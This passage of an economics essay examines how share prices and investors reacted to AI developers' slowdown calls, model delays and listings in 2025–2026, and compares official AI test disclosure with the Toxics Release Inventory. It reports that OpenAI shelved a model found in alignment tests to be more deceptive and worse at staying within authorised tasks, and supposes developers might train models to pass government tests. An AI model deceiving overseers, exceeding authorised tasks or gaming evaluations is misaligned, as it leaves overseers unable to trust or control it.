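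The problem of simultaneous news is clearest with SoftBank, whose shares fell 10.7% in Tokyo, by Choe's figure. Altman had endorsed a slowdown that weekend, and had also postponed OpenAI's listing, which delayed a large gain for SoftBank. An event study cannot separate the effects of the endorsement and the postponement. It also cannot isolate the effect of the fears Anthropic's staff had expressed publicly, because Evan Hubinger's estimate and Jacob Coxon's resignation had come out only days earlier.

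### Why Alphabet and Meta rose

In September, Roytburg quoted two analysts who gave different explanations for the gains at the big AI spenders. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson argued that if AI progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they had. Their spending would fall while their revenue kept growing. He compared this to Amazon's cash flow after the company stopped expanding its warehouses at the end of the pandemic.

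Dan Ives, a technology analyst, thought that a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta and other developers time to catch up.

The price rise is consistent with both explanations, but they differ on whether shareholders would support caution. If Luria is right, Alphabet's shareholders should welcome a slowdown across the industry, including at Alphabet. The worked example assumed that waiting together would cost each company's owners up to 2.8% of its value, but the owners of a company that spends enormous sums on data centres could lose less or even gain. If Ives is right, Alphabet's shareholders should want only its rivals to slow down.

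For chipmakers' shareholders, a general slowdown is clearly bad because it means fewer orders. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, called a slowdown a considerable new risk for chipmakers, according to BÖRSE ONLINE, although he doubted a major one would happen. The leading developers had only recently started large new infrastructure projects.

Anthropic also carried on with its listing. Two days after its chief executive called for a slowdown, Randall reported that the company was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

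### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

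OpenAI gave up a release for a stated safety reason and then asked investors for money about a week later, which is the closest thing to an experiment on whether investors punish caution. It sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and had to settle for less money at a lower valuation. But by Dina's figures, the $1.25 trillion valuation that investors accepted in November was still almost 40% higher than the $908 billion implied by secondary sales in July.

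So shelving a model did not drive investors away. It may have contributed to the lower price, since a model released in October would have brought in revenue that quarter, but the reports attributed the drop to weak revenue and a change in accounting. The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so investors never had to value the company with no new model expected soon.

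No investor is reported to have asked OpenAI to shelve the model, or to have objected when it did. This counts slightly against Altman's worry that shareholders would make such decisions harder, although he was worried about public shareholders and these investors were private.

### Anthropic's offering at $83

Despite the long list of dangers in Anthropic's prospectus, buyers took almost a fifth more shares than the company had planned to sell, at a price 6% above the top of its expected range. Anthropic raised a total of $119.5 billion, including an extra allotment and the chip companies' separate purchase, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

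The offer price was also about 40% higher than the June figure of $59. Amodei's call to slow down came between the two dates.

The warnings may still have had some effect. Revenue was growing very quickly, and the price might have risen more without them. At $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion it had considered in September. In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) connects the lower figure to falling public support for AI and data centres around the November elections. Safety fears may be part of that decline in support, along with concerns about electricity bills and jobs.

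The share price was then hard to interpret for several days. The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, when American indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI, as Stan reported. Before trading opened the next morning, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported them down 6%, while The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares fall as fears over AI boom dominate* (2026) reported them down 10%. They fell 12% to $85.12 that morning, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026), and closed at $88.91, down about 8%.

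Technology shares were falling around the world, and journalists attributed this to concern about the scale of AI spending. Some investors bought during the fall. Cathie Wood's fund company, ARK, bought $90.8 million of shares, and she described the market as "climbing a wall of worry".

By 24 November the share price was below $83, and it fell another 8% the following day. Tangermann lists higher-than-expected inflation, new tariffs and turmoil over Nvidia's leadership as causes. The seven founders had also filed to sell $1.96 billion of their shares, but this was only about 1.4% of what their holdings were worth at the offer price, and people who have had most of their wealth in one company for years have good reason to sell a little.

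An event study could have shown little about any of this, because estimating Anthropic's β takes months of trading data and Anthropic had been listed for less than a week.

### When a delay moved a share price

In May 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was delaying Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family. Meta's shares fell about 2.4% that day, while the S&P 500 rose 0.4%. If Meta's β is 1.3, its shares would normally have gained 0.5%, so the abnormal return was about −2.9%, or almost $50 billion in market value.

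This is roughly in line with the $60 billion that a three-month delay cost in the worked example, even though Meta made nearly all its money from advertising. But Meta delayed Behemoth because its engineers were reportedly struggling to make it much better than its predecessors, not because of safety, so investors learned that the model was weak as well as late. A delay to fix a safety flaw in an excellent model might cost less, and might even advertise the model, as the warnings about Mythos arguably did.

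Investors' reaction to Apple's delay that March is harder to interpret. Apple announced on a Friday that it would postpone a more capable version of Siri, and its shares rose that day. On Monday they fell 4.9%, but the S&P 500 also fell 2.7% on fears about tariffs and a recession. With a β of 1.2, Apple's abnormal return on Monday was only −1.7%.

Losing ground to competitors seems to move share prices more than any of these delays did. RTTNews' *Alphabet Shares Fall As AI Talent Departures And Competitive Concerns Weigh* (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% on 22 June, on course for their worst day in about a year, after AI researchers left and investors worried about its rivals. Alphabet had not postponed anything. If its managers watch the share price, the fall gave them a much stronger reason to keep up with rivals than any safety warning has yet given them to slow down.

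### Has any investor asked for a delay?

No investor is known to have publicly asked a frontier developer to delay a model because of a government test result. Coverage of the June order and the September sell-off quotes analysts on how slower development would affect profits, but quotes no shareholder asking for slower development. New York City's comptroller and SOC Investment Group asked Anthropic to delay its share sale, but did not ask it to delay a model.

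This absence fits the claim that investor pressure is weak, but investors have had few chances to prove it wrong. The American testers had stopped publishing their reports on particular systems, and a private request from an investor might never become known. The most critical finding the American institute published, in 2025, was about models from DeepSeek, which belonged to its founder's hedge fund, so no outside shareholder could have sold its shares or complained to its board.

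### The Toxics Release Inventory

Official disclosure has influenced shareholders in another industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required US factories to report how much they released of each of about 300 toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures every year as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law does not limit releases, so a factory that reports a very large figure can keep operating as before.

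James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) is an event study of the first figures, which the agency published in June 1989. Listed companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Those that had reported more chemicals lost more.

This is a small loss for a big manufacturer, but Hamilton could detect it by averaging over hundreds of companies. They all had the same event date, so other bad news for manufacturers might have caused part of the fall. But such news would not as easily explain why companies that had reported more chemicals lost more.

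Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries, without anyone needing to win a shareholder vote. This is probably the best evidence that a government body with no power to stop what companies are doing can still change their behaviour through their investors.

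The result has some weaknesses. Companies that pollute heavily per dollar of sales may find large cuts easier, and some would have cut emissions anyway because they expected the stricter clean air law that Congress passed in 1990. Factories also estimated their own releases, so a company could improve its figures by changing its calculation method.

Investor pressure can also improve the published number without solving the problem. Madhu Khanna, Wilma Quimio and Dora Bojilova (1998) studied chemical companies after the data was published in later years. Companies whose shares had fallen released less waste on site but sent more elsewhere, and their total waste hardly changed. An AI developer under similar pressure might train its models to do well on the government's tests and improve little else.

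### Why the chemical figures worked

Investors could compare polluters because factories reported releases of the same chemicals, in pounds, for the same year, and newspapers printed lists of the worst. An investor who learns that testers found a serious flaw in Claude can't tell whether Gemini would have done better, because the American cyber benchmarks are classified and testers examine different models at different times, often with different safeguards.

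**Many of the polluters had listed shares.** Until 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private, so a warning about their models could not move a daily share price. Today a published finding about Claude, Gemini, Grok or one of Meta's models would reach a liquid market within minutes. This is an improvement, although OpenAI still has no listed shares.

**Investors could expect companies to pay for pollution.** Under the Superfund law of 1980, companies had to pay to clean up contaminated land, often even if the dumping had been legal at the time. A large figure in the inventory suggested future clean-up costs, lawsuits and tighter regulation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly later found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in penalties, which suggests that shareholders cared mostly about what pollution would cost the company.

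For AI developers, the bill is the hardest of the three to reproduce. An investor in 1989 could look up what it had cost to clean up similar sites. No court has yet decided what a developer owes when someone else uses its model to attack a water company, and if the damage exceeded the developer's value, its shareholders would not have to pay the rest.
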